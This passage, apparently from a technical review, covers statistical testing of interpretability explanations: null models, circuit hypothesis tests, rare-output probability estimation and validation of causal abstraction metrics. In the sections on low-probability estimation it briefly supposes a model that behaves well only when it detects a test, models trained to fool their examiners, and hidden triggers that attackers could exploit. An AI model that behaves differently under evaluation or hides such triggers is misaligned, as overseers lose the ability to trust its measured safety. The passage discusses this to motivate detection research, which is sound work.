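| Circuit faithfulness | What does the network output on this input? (The circuit answers with everything outside it ablated.) | Subsets of the network's connections | KL divergence between the circuit's output and the network's |
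| Interchange intervention accuracy | What does the network output after this swap? | Alignments between an algorithm and the network | 1 if wrong, 0 if right |

Probe accuracy and interchange intervention accuracy are then both 1 − L(e), but for different questions, so unit B in the original coin network can score perfectly with a probe but only at chance with swaps. Faithfulness fits the scheme when researchers measure it as a divergence, but not when they use the ratio described earlier, because that ratio is not an average error.

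The formalism makes the analyst's choices explicit and shows which numbers are estimates, though it proves nothing new about any of these measures. Suppose an accuracy of 0.85 comes from 200 independent swaps. The standard error is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 200), or about 0.025, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 0.80 to 0.90. Papers typically report the accuracy without the interval. If the analyst also used those 200 swaps to search for the alignment, the interval is too optimistic.

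### Four kinds of failure

Critics often use "fragile" to describe several problems with interpretability results. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four of them, and the toy networks in earlier sections provide an example of each.

| Failure | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error: the sample misleads | In ten runs with B set to 1, the output happens to be 1 seven times | More data, and correction for multiple comparisons |
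| Misspecification: no allowed explanation fits | A linear probe for the exclusive-or of two bits | A wider class of explanations |
| Non-identifiability: several explanations fit equally well | In the OR network, a circuit with only A and one with only B are both perfectly faithful | Different questions, or a narrower class |
| Mismatch: the measured quantity is not the one in the claim | Citing a probe's accuracy on B as evidence that the network uses B | Null models, or a more modest claim |

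More data cures only estimation error. The paper regards non-identifiability as the most serious of the four.

### A test against random networks

Many claims about trained networks imply that a random network would do worse. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this into a significance test:

1. Choose a score, such as a probe's accuracy or a circuit's faithfulness.
2. Run the whole analysis on the trained network and record the score.
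3. Create B networks with the same design and new random weights.
4. Run the same analysis on each of them, including any training or search, and record the scores.
5. Count the random networks that score at least as high as the trained one. If there are k of them, the p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

If the trained network were no different from the B random ones, its score would be equally likely to have any rank among the B + 1 scores. It would come first with probability 1/(B + 1), which is the smallest p-value the test can give. This minimum is 0.048 with 20 random networks, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, and 0.0099 with 100.

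A test with 20 random networks is therefore valid but not sensitive. If even one of them matches the trained network, p rises to 2/21, or 0.095. Twenty is also too few for running several tests at once. An analyst who tests all 12 layers of BERT with a Bonferroni correction needs a p-value of at most 0.05/12 for each layer, which requires at least 239 random networks.

The paper tries the test on three probing tasks, with 100 random networks for each. The first task again uses film reviews, now with 1,000 sentences and a trained BERT. Probes on every layer predicted sentiment much better than guessing, but the test could not distinguish the trained network from the random ones at any layer. This shows that a comparison with guessing greatly overstates the evidence. It doesn't prove that BERT's layers add nothing, and the advantage over random networks did grow in the later layers.

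For parts of speech, only the middle layers outperform the random networks. The other layers also contain the information, but most of it is already present in the vectors for individual words, and random layers preserve it.

The last task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using Pythia-160M. In the random networks, only the layers above the trained word vectors were random. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variance in location. With random layers, this fell to about 38% by the end of the network. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, finishing about 25 standard deviations above them. Training the layers therefore improved the predictions somewhat, but much of the location information was already in the word vectors.

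### Three tests on six circuits

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) had already applied significance tests to circuits and set three demanding standards.

Equivalence requires that the circuit and the full network each outscore the other about half the time. A circuit fails if the data show that it outscores the network less than 40% or more than 60% of the time.

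After the analyst removes the circuit, the remaining network's score should be statistically independent of the full network's score. Otherwise, some of the relevant information must lie outside the circuit.

**Minimality** means that every connection in the circuit should matter. For comparison with irrelevant connections, the team added random paths to the circuit and measured the effect of removing a connection from one of them. A circuit fails if any of its own connections does not reliably have a larger effect than 90% of these added connections, after a Bonferroni correction for the number of connections tested.

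The team applied the tests to six published circuits. Two came from transformers that researchers had made by compiling a program into the weights, so the correct circuit was known.

| Task | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the proportion of x's in a sequence (compiled) | pass | pass | pass |
| Reversing a sequence (compiled) | pass | pass | pass |
| Continuing repeated text (induction) | fail | pass | pass |
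| Naming the indirect object (Mary and John) | fail | fail | fail |
| Choosing a later year (greater-than) | fail | fail | fail |
| Completing a Python docstring | fail | fail | pass |

Circuits that are correct by construction pass the tests, but all four circuits that people discovered in trained models fail at least one. The two that fail every test come from GPT-2 small, and the other two, the induction and docstring circuits, come from smaller models.

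Passing one of these tests is weaker evidence than failing it, because the null hypothesis in each is that the circuit meets the standard, and a circuit can pass because there were too few data to reveal its faults. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real fault. The equivalence test also considers only how often the circuit scores higher than the network, not by how much. A circuit that scored 0.001 below the network on every input would fail, but one that scored far above it on half the inputs and far below it on the other half would pass.

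The same circuits do better on their more lenient tests, which compare a circuit with random ones. The circuits for indirect objects and greater-than were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the network's connections. Removing any of the four discovered circuits did more harm than removing an equally large random circuit from the rest of the network, so the circuits are far from arbitrary. But the team could delete about half of the connections in the greater-than circuit, and about a fifth of those in the indirect-object circuit, with little loss of faithfulness, so these two circuits include a good deal that the task doesn't need.

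### Choosing among thousands of connections

Shi's minimality test checks a finished circuit. False findings are more likely while an analyst is searching for a circuit, because there are many candidates. If a tool tests 10,000 connections that do nothing, each at the 5% significance level, it will select about 500 of them.

*Global Information Thresholding for Sufficient and Necessary Circuits*, presented in 2026, includes error control in how it selects a circuit's connections. According to its abstract, the method keeps connections whose marginal contribution exceeds a single threshold for the whole network, and combines this with a statistical threshold derived from a null hypothesis. It aims to control the family-wise error rate, the probability of selecting even one connection that should not be there. However, the scores come from an attribution method, so the guarantee is limited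 by how well those scores match the real effect of removing a connection.

Family-wise control is strict. Testing 10,000 connections with the random-network test and a Bonferroni correction would require about 200,000 random networks. A looser standard is the false discovery rate, the expected share of selected items that are false. At a rate of 10%, a list of 100 features may contain about ten mistakes, which is acceptable if someone will later check the list by intervention.

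*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) takes this approach to autoencoder features in Pythia-70M, using sentences labelled by sentiment. It compares each feature with a "knockoff", a synthetic copy. The knockoffs have the same correlations with one another as the original features, but add no information about the label beyond what the originals already supply. A feature is selected only if it predicts the label clearly better than its knockoff does. The number of knockoffs that predict the label clearly better than their originals gives an estimate of how many selected features are false. The test still measures only prediction, so a feature that behaved like unit B could pass.

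Correcting for multiple comparisons reduces only the false positives that arise by chance. Excluding effects that are real but irrelevant, like those of many attention heads in the study of patients' notes, requires a matched control.

### A probability for each explanation

A significance test gives a verdict on one explanation at a time. The Bayesian alternative is to spread probability over all of them. The analyst starts with a prior, π(e), which might favour small circuits, and specifies a likelihood, P(data | e), the probability of the measurements if explanation e were right. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior:

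π(e | data) ∝ P(data | e) × π(e)

Suppose an analyst of the original coin network thinks it equally likely that the output copies A and that it copies B. However many runs the analyst records, these probabilities stay at ½ each, because both explanations predict the same records. An intervention that sets B to the opposite of the coin distinguishes them. If the output still matches the coin, the probability that it copies A goes to 1. A posterior shows when the evidence does not distinguish between explanations. It can also guide the next experiment, which should be the one likely to reduce the uncertainty most.

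Nobody appears to have computed a posterior over the circuits of a language model, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes doing so as future work. One obstacle is the number of candidate circuits, since the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small form about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets. Specifying the likelihood is harder. Real circuits never match the network exactly, so the analyst has to decide how probable an error of a given size should be, and that decision determines how quickly the posterior concentrates on one circuit.

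Researchers can instead use less computation by resampling the prompts many times and recording how often the search selects each connection. This shows how much a circuit depends on the particular sample, and *Certified Circuits* (2026) seeks to guarantee that circuits remain stable when the prompts change. But a selection frequency is not a posterior probability. In the OR network, a search that always tries to remove B first would select A 100% of the time, even though B does just as well.

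### Objections

Some researchers would rather improve their methods than add statistics to them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* replies that many of the improvements so far have been statistical, introduced one method at a time, such as control tasks for probes and random baselines for autoencoders. This seems right, but the objection is partly right too, because some improvements were not statistical. Amnesic probing helped because it let researchers answer a better question, which adding error bars to the original probes would not have done.

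Another objection is that requiring a p-value for every hunch would hamper exploratory work. For this reason, the paper exempts work meant to generate hypotheses. But a false hunch can seem confirmed if an analyst tests it on the same data that suggested it. Suppose that 1,000 heads have no effect, and that each measurement contains noise with a standard deviation of 1. The largest of the 1,000 measured effects will be about 3.2 on average, but the same head will average zero on new prompts. Setting some prompts aside for the final test avoids this problem and has little downside.

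The most serious objection is that analysts can choose a bad null model. Shuffling the labels, for instance, destroys any link between activations and sentiment, so the probe on a random BERT would pass that test easily. Rotating the activations at random can test a claim about individual neurons but not a linear probe, which can rotate its weights to match and score exactly as before. Even a comparison with random weights is harder for some claims to pass than for others, depending on how much of the answer is already in the words.

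The paper replies that comparison with each null model answers a different question, and that researchers should report which one they used. It says they should also report their choice of questions, explanations and error measure, which an analyst could pick to favour a preferred result. Disclosure lets readers notice a bad choice but does not prevent one. The paper also acknowledges that beating a random network is an easy test to pass. Training might well produce a unit like B, and a probe on that unit could beat every random network in the comparison.

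## The case for judging explanations by the probabilities they help calculate

An explanation can score higher on a trained network than on any random one and still be of little use. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, proposes a harder test: a good explanation should let someone calculate how often a network does something, with less computation or more accuracy than running the network many times and counting. Related work requires a proof that the network succeeds at least a certain share of the time. Both approaches require an explanation to help calculate or bound a probability, whereas error bars and null models use probability to express doubt about the explanation.

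### Why counting fails at one in a billion

Suppose a language model gives a dangerous answer to one request in a billion. The chance of seeing even one such answer in 65,536 test runs is about 1 in 15,000. An analyst would almost certainly see none, and the same would be true if the rate were one in a trillion. Seeing none only supports the claim, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 1 in 22,000.

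If a model gives a dangerous answer once in a billion runs on average, a billion runs have a 63% chance of producing at least one. The relative error of a count is roughly one over the square root of the number of hits, so estimating the rate to within 10% takes about 100 hits, or 100 billion runs. But a service that handled a billion requests a day would give such an answer about once a day, and more often if users learned what triggers it.

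Knowing how the network works could make the calculation far easier. *Competing with sampling* (Alignment Research Center, 2025) gives the example of a catastrophe that occurs only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million, so the joint probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this by counting catastrophes would take about 10¹⁸ runs. A few million runs are enough to estimate each condition's probability roughly, and the three estimates can then be multiplied. Multiplying is valid only because the conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher.

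### Independent until shown otherwise

Analysts can seldom prove that two parts of a network are independent. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, suggest assuming it by default:

P(A and B) ≈ P(A) × P(B)

The analyst keeps this estimate until someone points out a connection between A and B, and then revises it. The result is called a heuristic estimate. Like a proof, it comes from reasoning about how the system works, but it accounts only for the connections found so far, whereas a proof has to rule out every connection that could upset the conclusion.

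A small network shows how a revision works. It has three independent inputs, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and two hidden units:

h₁ = (x₁ + x₂) / √2

h₂ = (x₂ + x₃) / √2

The network gives a dangerous output when h₁ + h₂ is greater than 6. Each unit has mean 0 and variance 1. If the two were independent, their sum would have variance 2 and standard deviation 1.41. The threshold would then be 4.24 standard deviations above the mean, and the probability of a dangerous output would be about 1 in 90,000.

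But the weights show that both units take x₂ as an input, so their covariance is ½. The variance of the sum is therefore 1 + 1 + 2 × ½ = 3, and the threshold is only 3.46 standard deviations above the mean. The corrected probability is about 1 in 3,800, or 24 times the first estimate. It's exact in this case, and the analyst obtained it without running the network. Sampling would need nearly 400,000 runs to estimate the probability to within about 10%.

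Corrections don't always help straight away. Christiano and his co-authors take their main example from number theory, where mathematicians have long estimated how many pairs of numbers x and x + 2 are both prime. There are 78,498 primes below a million, so a number in that range has a 7.85% chance of being prime. Squaring this gives an estimate of 6,162 pairs. The estimate changes as one adds facts about divisibility:

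| Facts taken into account | Estimated pairs below a million |
|---|---|
| How common primes are | 6,162 |
| Also, x and x + 2 are both odd or both even | 12,324 |
| Also, divisibility by 3 | 9,243 |
| Also, divisibility by 5 | 8,665 |
| Also, divisibility by every larger prime | 8,136 |
| Actual number | 8,169 |

The reasoning in the second row is correct but makes the estimate worse. Christiano and colleagues accept that no estimator is likely to improve with every valid argument. A default estimate can also be far off. It is again about 6,162 for prime pairs x and x + 1, but the only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even.

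Nobody has yet turned this style of reasoning into a general procedure. Christiano's team lists six properties a good estimator should have. For example, estimates of two quantities should add up to the estimate of their sum, and irrelevant arguments should not change an estimate. The team knows of no estimator with all six. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) explores a further condition, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

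### Rare outputs in small language models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, turned the problem into a benchmark. The task was to estimate how often a transformer would give a particular token the highest logit on random inputs. They used models with one, two and four layers and eight kinds of input, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or Spanish tokens. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) inputs of each kind, then chose 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could use only as much computation as 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs of the model.

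They compared two approaches. In importance sampling, the analyst draws inputs from a different distribution, q, that produces the rare output more often, and corrects for the change. If p is the original distribution, then

P(rare output) = average over x drawn from q of [p(x)/q(x)] × 1[rare output on x]

where 1[...] is 1 if the output occurs and 0 otherwise. Suppose that the triggering inputs have a total probability of 10⁻⁹ under p and 10⁻³ under q. In 65,536 runs the analyst can then expect about 66 hits. Each counts for a millionth on average, so the estimate comes out near 10⁻⁹. Wu and Hilton used the network's gradients to find a suitable q.

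In the other approach, activation extrapolation, the analyst records activations on ordinary inputs, fits a distribution to them, and calculates how much of that distribution falls in the region that would produce the rare output. This doesn't require finding an input that triggers the output. The best version splits each final activation vector into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. Pairing every first part with every second part then turns 65,536 recorded activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones.

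Importance sampling did best at all three model sizes, and both approaches beat plain sampling. Of the two importance samplers, the simpler one, which treats each input token separately, did better on smaller models, while the one that allows for interactions between tokens did better on larger models.

Wu and Hilton still prefer to develop extrapolation, because importance sampling works only if someone can find inputs that trigger the behaviour. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that turns any input into 256 scrambled bits. Finding an input that produces a particular output is computationally infeasible, but treating the bits as independent coin flips gives a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶. A dangerous model might likewise respond to a trigger that no search could find. Extrapolation would also offer a new way to train models, by lowering the extrapolated estimate,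 whereas training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate amounts to training on the bad inputs the search has found, which developers already do.

The ranking is less secure than it looks because it depends on an adjustment that requires knowing the true probabilities, which would be unknown in practice. Importance sampling often found no triggering input and returned an estimate of zero, for which the error measure is undefined. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted every method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) replaces the measure with one that can handle zeros and introduces a method that approaches the rare event in stages. If each of nine stages has a probability of one in ten given the one before, the event has a probability of one in a billion, but every stage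 is common enough to estimate.

The best method in their tests depends on how the score weighs overestimates against underestimates. When the two count about equally, the staged method beats the earlier ones on the one- and four-layer models and roughly ties with extrapolation on the two-layer model. When underestimates count for much more, extrapolation beats the staged method because its estimates tend to be too high. Wu and Hilton's original measure penalizes underestimates more, with a penalty of about 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. Even the "true" probabilities are imprecise for the rarest events. At a probability of one in a billion, 4.3 billion runs produce about four hits, so the standard error is 48%.

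### Estimating without samples

According to the summary of a talk on this work, *Low probability estimation*, the Center's team then moved to simpler networks and a more precise goal, which it calls the matching sampling principle. Suppose someone estimates a network's average output from 1,000 random runs. The principle is that for any network, some explanation no longer than the network's list of parameters would allow an equally accurate estimate in the same computing time, by reasoning from the network's structure. The Center requires the explanation to work for many randomly chosen questions about the network, so that it can't simply state the answer.

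This is a conjecture. The Center expects the explanations to be in a formal language that only an algorithm would use, and perhaps to be as long and as hard to read as the network itself. Most interpretability researchers want a shorter account that a person can follow, so an explanation could pass this test and still be useless to them.

The Center is also unusually strict about what counts as reasoning from structure. Suppose a network takes n-bit inputs, a simple argument suggests that its average output is 0, and 100 test inputs all give an output of 1. Sampling would give an estimated average of 1, but the Center's kind of estimator would give 100/2ⁿ, because there is no known structural reason to expect the untested inputs to resemble the tested ones. This rule makes sense for a model that might behave well only when it detects a test, though it seems perverse for an ordinary program.

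In May 2026 the Center published its most complete result so far. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multi-layer perceptrons with random weights and normally distributed inputs. Its method follows the distribution of activations through the network one layer at a time, as in the example with h₁ and h₂. It describes each distribution by its cumulants, a series of statistics that starts with the means, followed by the variances and covariances. Later cumulants measure departures from a normal distribution, and the method includes them because a nonlinear layer distorts the distribution. For example, the ReLU function replaces negative values with zero, so it turns a normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1 into a lopsided one with mean 0.40 and variance 0.34.

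For networks 256 units wide with two hidden layers, the best versions had around 1,000 times less squared error than sampling that used the same number of arithmetic operations. With four hidden layers, they had 10 to 100 times less. With eight, the versions that tracked the most cumulants did worse than sampling. The method did especially well on rare events. Using about as much arithmetic as 5,695 sampled runs, it estimated probabilities near one in 570,000 with a relative error of less than 30%. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the basic algorithm dates from 2022, but the center's researchers did not find the details that make it accurate until they set out to beat sampling.

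Networks with random weights are the easier case because they contain no learned structure that could make the presumption of independence fail. Training creates such structure, and someone has to find it and pass it to the estimator. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal overview by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, says the Center doesn't fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type. The Center plans to record structure as it forms during training, because the finished weights might hide it. Such hiding is plausible because most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. In *returning to arc*, the Center's executive director calls the agenda "an ambitious bet", which seems fair.

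### Proofs as a measure of understanding

A heuristic estimate can be wrong without warning. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) wanted guarantees, so in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* they proved lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers. They trained 151 of them, each with one attention head and no MLP, to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each proof consists of a program that computes a bound from a model's weights and a mathematical argument that the bound is never higher than the model's true accuracy.

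Running a model on all 16.8 million possible inputs gives its exact accuracy and requires no understanding. The team worked out how the models solve the task so that a proof could skip most of this checking. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and copies whatever it attends to. Using such facts, the team proved, for example, that if a model is right on certain simpler inputs, with at most three distinct numbers, it must also be right on the more varied inputs built from them.

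| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations needed | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 99.9% | 140 trillion | 1 billion |
| Check only the simpler inputs | 95.3% | 34 million | 16,000 |
| Use the full account of the mechanism | 70.2% | 2 million | 8,000 |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding terms | 34.9% | 2 million | 8,000 |

The last column counts the numbers still needed to describe the model's behaviour fully, given the structure the proof assumes. Proofs that left less unexplained were generally shorter. But shorter proofs gave weaker guarantees, because the account of the mechanism is only approximately right and the proof must assume the worst case for whatever it leaves out. Among proofs of similar length, those based on a more accurate simplification gave better guarantees. The team therefore proposes to judge an explanation by how short a proof it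 allows and how close the guarantee comes to the true accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends this method for judging the accuracy and simplicity of causal explanations found in other ways.

A weak guarantee can also result from the proof. In the last two rows of the table, the account of the mechanism leaves the same number of dimensions unexplained, but a better way of adding two terms doubled the guaranteed accuracy. The score therefore depends on the ingenuity of the proof as well as the quality of the explanation.

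The main obstacle is that small errors accumulate. Suppose that the correct answer leads its nearest rival by 3 logits, and that an explanation leaves out 100 small terms, each of which could shift the lead by 0.1 in either direction. A proof has to allow for all 100 shifting the lead the same way, by 10 in total, so it can't guarantee that the correct answer stays ahead. If the terms are independent, they largely cancel and the typical shift is about 1. Gross and colleagues ran into this problem when they simplified three of the model's weight matrices separately. The worst-case error in the product was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel, and suggest settling for heuristic guarantees about the typical case, which would bring back the presumption of independence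 and give up certainty.

Researchers have since written useful proofs for transformers that do modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) and related algebraic operations. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports that more detailed explanations again gave better guarantees, but that people still write the proofs by hand, which is the main barrier to producing them for larger models.

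### Small networks and artificial inputs

One objection is that all these networks are tiny or random. The language models in the rare-output benchmark have at most four layers, and Parulekar and Liu say that nobody has tested whether their findings hold at modern scale. The Center replies that an algorithm could build the explanation alongside the network using about as much compute as training, but this is also a conjecture. The proofs are also far too weak to rule out rare disasters. A guarantee of 95.3% accuracy allows failure on about one input in 21, and excluding a one-in-a-billion failure would require a guarantee of 99.9999999%.

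The benchmark's outputs are also unrealistic, since a developer could block a dangerous token. Wu and Hilton reply that the same definitions cover more complex behaviour, such as writing code in which a second model finds a bug. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) take a step towards this in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, where they estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to a particular request. They steer a copy of the model towards harmful answers, sample from it, and reweight the results by importance sampling. This makes it feasible to estimate probabilities for full answers, but only for one prompt at a time, and it relies on the steered copy producing the same kinds of harm as the original.

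The choice of inputs is a deeper problem, because a probability means little without a distribution. Wu and Hilton drew each token independently, which produces gibberish, and they suggest using text from a separate generative model instead. The difficulty for the Center's researchers is that nobody can write the distribution of real requests as a formula. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* argues that it is safe to learn about the inputs from samples, but not about the model, because training may have shaped the model to fool its examiners, while nothing has shaped the world to do so. That is reasonable for ordinary users but not for attackers, who choose their inputs to make the model fail.

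Wu and Hilton propose catching a model that behaves well only in training by using a distribution broad enough to give every input the model could meet in deployment at least a small probability. Such a distribution would also cover attackers' inputs, but the probability of failure under it would no longer predict how often the model fails in use. Someone who knows a trigger with a probability of 10⁻¹² under the broad distribution could send it in every request. The estimate could still reveal that a trigger exists, or give developers a quantity to reduce in training, but only if it is accurate at probabilities far below any that anyone has been able to check in a language model.

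## Do causal measures separate right explanations from wrong ones better than correlational ones?

The coin network's wiring shows that a probe's perfect score on unit B is misleading. Nobody knows the right explanation of a trained language model in advance, so a measure could rank wrong explanations above right ones without anyone noticing. Researchers can test the measures on systems they already understand, or check whether different measures agree on systems they don't yet understand.

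### Ten systems with known explanations

Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, assembled ten systems for which scientists or engineers already accept a simpler explanation. Each system comes with a detailed simulation, a simpler causal model and an alignment map between them. The team then broke the simulation, the model or the map on purpose. Six of the ten give an idea of the range:

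| System | Detailed simulation | Right explanation | One broken version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | 128 interacting particles | Ideal gas law | Wrong exponent on temperature |
| Predators and prey | Individual animals | Lotka–Volterra equations | Simulated animals also die of old age |
| Adder circuit | Individual wires | Arithmetic on two-bit numbers | OR in place of exclusive-or |
| Fly embryo | Gene network across six cells | A signal in one cell switches on a gene in its neighbours | Map points to cells that aren't neighbours |
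| MOS 6502 processor | Individual transistors | The processor's instructions | One bit of a register stuck at 0 |
| Transformer | Activations of a compiled network | Program that ranks three tokens | Ranks in reverse order |

The others are two models of heat diffusion, a magnet and a transistor circuit.

The team scored the right and broken versions with more than thirty metrics from four families:

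- observational metrics, which compare outputs on ordinary inputs
- functional metrics, which compare how the outputs respond when the inputs change
- information-theoretic and representational metrics, including probe accuracy
- causal metrics, which intervene on internal variables and include interchange intervention accuracy

After rescaling, 0 means no error and 1 means the maximum error. A metric passed if its error was at most 0.10 for a right explanation and at least 0.15 for a broken one. The team settled on these thresholds after seeing the scores, so it also reported AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen broken explanation gets a higher error than a randomly chosen right one.

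Metrics based on causal abstraction had the highest AUROC and worked on every system. Several functional and information-theoretic metrics gave high errors even to right explanations, while others failed to detect many broken ones. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the lower-scoring metrics, though. Sobol indices, which divide the variation in output among the inputs, had too few samples on several systems, and Méloux and his co-authors warn against concluding that they are uninformative. Probe accuracy was always perfect on some systems with continuous variables because there was only one label to predict.

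### The Causal Abstraction Error

The most successful metric was a new one, the Causal Abstraction Error (CAE). In the earlier notation, with N now the detailed simulation and A the simpler model,

CAE = average over i and x of D(A with ω(i), run on τ(x); τ(N with i, run on x))

D is a distance between the two results, such as the squared difference. One version of the calculation goes as follows:

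1. Choose at random how many of the simpler model's variables to set, which ones, and to what values.
2. Set the matching variables in the simulation to a state that the map translates into those values.
3. In some runs, also overwrite every simulated variable that the explanation leaves out with random noise.
4. Run both models, translate the simulation's result, and measure the distance.
5. Average over many runs.

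Step 3 tests for omitted variables. The simpler model contains nothing that corresponds to the noise, so any change the noise causes in the output counts as an error. Suppose a system computes y = m OR (a XOR b), a and b are equal unless someone disturbs them, and the explanation is y = m. Setting m alone never reveals the mistake. If the analyst sets m, a and b to 0 or 1 at random, the explanation is wrong whenever m = 0 and a ≠ b, which is a quarter of the time.

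Interchange accuracy uses only values copied from other runs. The CAE can draw values from a variable's whole range, including values that no input produces, and it measures the size of the error.

### Six errors that ordinary data don't reveal

The team also built six small systems in which the broken explanation gives the right output until someone intervenes. They counted the error as caught if a metric's scores for the right and broken versions differed significantly over 100 runs.

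| Error | The system | The broken explanation | Interchange accuracy | CAE without step 3 | Full CAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden confounder | A food supply scales the final number of prey | Only the starting populations matter | missed | missed | caught |
| Hidden backup path | y = m OR (a XOR b) | y = m | missed | missed | caught |
| Wrong intermediate value | m = 2x, z = m + 3 | m = 3x, z = ⅔m + 3 | missed | caught | caught |
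| Spurious mediator | m = 2x + 1, y = 3x + 2 | m = 2x + 1, y = 1.5m + 0.5 | caught | caught | caught |
| Unreachable state | y = 1 if m ≥ 2, and m is only ever 0 or 2 | y = 1 if m ≥ 1 | caught | caught | caught |
| Missing arrow | m = 2x + 1, y = 1.5m + 0.5 | m = 2x + 1, y = 3x + 2 | missed | caught | caught |

No observational, functional or information-theoretic metric caught the errors consistently. This result was nearly guaranteed, because the team designed the errors to be undetectable without interventions. It shows that such errors can exist, but not that they are common in published explanations. The team also designed both the CAE and the tests. The two errors that only the full CAE caught both involve omitted variables, which step 3 is designed to find.

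Interchange accuracy missed the wrong intermediate value because the system and the explanation each receive their own value of m. If the source input is x = 2, the system gets m = 4 and the explanation gets m = 6, and both output 7. The CAE sets m to 6 in both, so the system outputs 9 and the explanation outputs 7. But it's debatable whether this explanation is wrong. If the alignment map multiplied the system's m by 1.5, the explanation would be exactly right. Unlike interchange accuracy, the CAE treats the units of m as part of the explanation.

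Two other results for interchange accuracy are puzzling. It failed to detect the missing arrow, even though swapping m changes y in the system but not in the broken explanation. It also detected the unreachable state, even though swaps between ordinary runs should never produce m = 1. Both results probably depend on how the team sampled its swaps and may not hold for other implementations. The omitted-variable errors are stronger evidence against interchange accuracy, because a swap intervenes only at the chosen location.

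Step 3 also has a drawback. For the unreachable state, the added noise raised the scores of both the right and wrong explanations, so the full CAE needed more interventions to tell them apart. On most of the ten main systems, the test has nothing to disturb, because every simulated variable either has a counterpart in the explanation or counts as an internal part of one. The evidence for the test therefore comes mainly from the two small examples.

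### Why rare errors need many interventions

On most systems, thirty interventions were enough to tell right explanations from broken ones almost every time. Explanations that fail only occasionally take more interventions to detect. If an explanation is wrong on a fraction p of interventions, the chance that none of n independent interventions reveals the error is (1 − p)ⁿ. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3/p interventions, or about 3,000 for an explanation that is wrong on one intervention in a thousand.

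Méloux and colleagues checked this with compiled transformers that rank between 2 and 15 tokens. Their broken explanation was wrong only when the first token was the smallest, which has probability 1/ℓ in a sequence of length ℓ. The number of interventions needed was roughly 2.5ℓ, as the formula predicts for these lengths. This number depended only on how rare the error was, not on the transformer's size, although each intervention takes more computation in a larger network.

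The 1/p rule assumes that a right explanation never fails, so a single mismatch is enough to reject an explanation. Explanations of trained networks are rarely that good. If the best available explanation already fails on 15% of swaps, an analyst who wants to detect one extra failure per hundred has to distinguish a success rate of 85% from one of 84%. Reducing the standard error to a third of a percentage point takes about 11,500 swaps, compared with 300 under the 1/p rule.

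The benchmark has other limits. All its high-level models are deterministic, so it doesn't test probabilistic explanations. The team supplied the alignment maps, and the CAE alone cannot rule out a map contrived to make a bad explanation pass. The only neural networks are small transformers compiled from a program, which lack the redundancy and incidental structure that training produces.

It is also unclear how finely the CAE can rank explanations that are both roughly right. In a dense gas, the ideal gas law fails before the van der Waals equation, which also accounts for the size and attraction of particles, and the CAE reflects this. In a thin gas, the van der Waals equation had a lower error than the ideal gas law for pressure (0.014 against 0.023) but a higher error for volume and temperature. Each figure is based on ten samples, so these differences may be noise.

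### Correlational and causal scores in language models

No trained language model has an agreed explanation to check scores against, so researchers compare correlational scores with the effects of interventions. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, asked whether a model relies on the same internal features when it writes out its reasoning before answering as when it answers directly. They used sparse autoencoders to list the features active at the answer in each case, for five models of up to 9 billion parameters and four sets of questions.

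Three correlational scores measured how much the two sets of features overlapped. For the causal score, the team removed the shared features from the run without written reasoning and recorded how much the answer's probability fell. Overlap was generally high, but the causal effect varied widely. For Llama-3.1-8B on a set of logic questions, the features' average cosine similarity was 0.91, yet removing the shared ones lowered the answer's probability by only 0.15.

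The rank correlations between overlap and causal effect were negligible to weak and varied widely between layers. Across the study, a case with above-median similarity had a 54% chance of an above-median causal effect, compared with about 50% by chance. The correlations may be weak partly because the similarity scores varied so little. In the Llama example, their standard deviation was only 0.025.

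The causal score can't be treated as ground truth either, because it correlates only weakly with other causal tests. In a small comparison on the same model and questions, its correlation was about 0.10 with tests that alter the written reasoning and 0.25 with a test that makes the model unlearn facts the reasoning uses. Causal measures intervene on different things, so they can disagree with one another about as much as they disagree with correlational ones.

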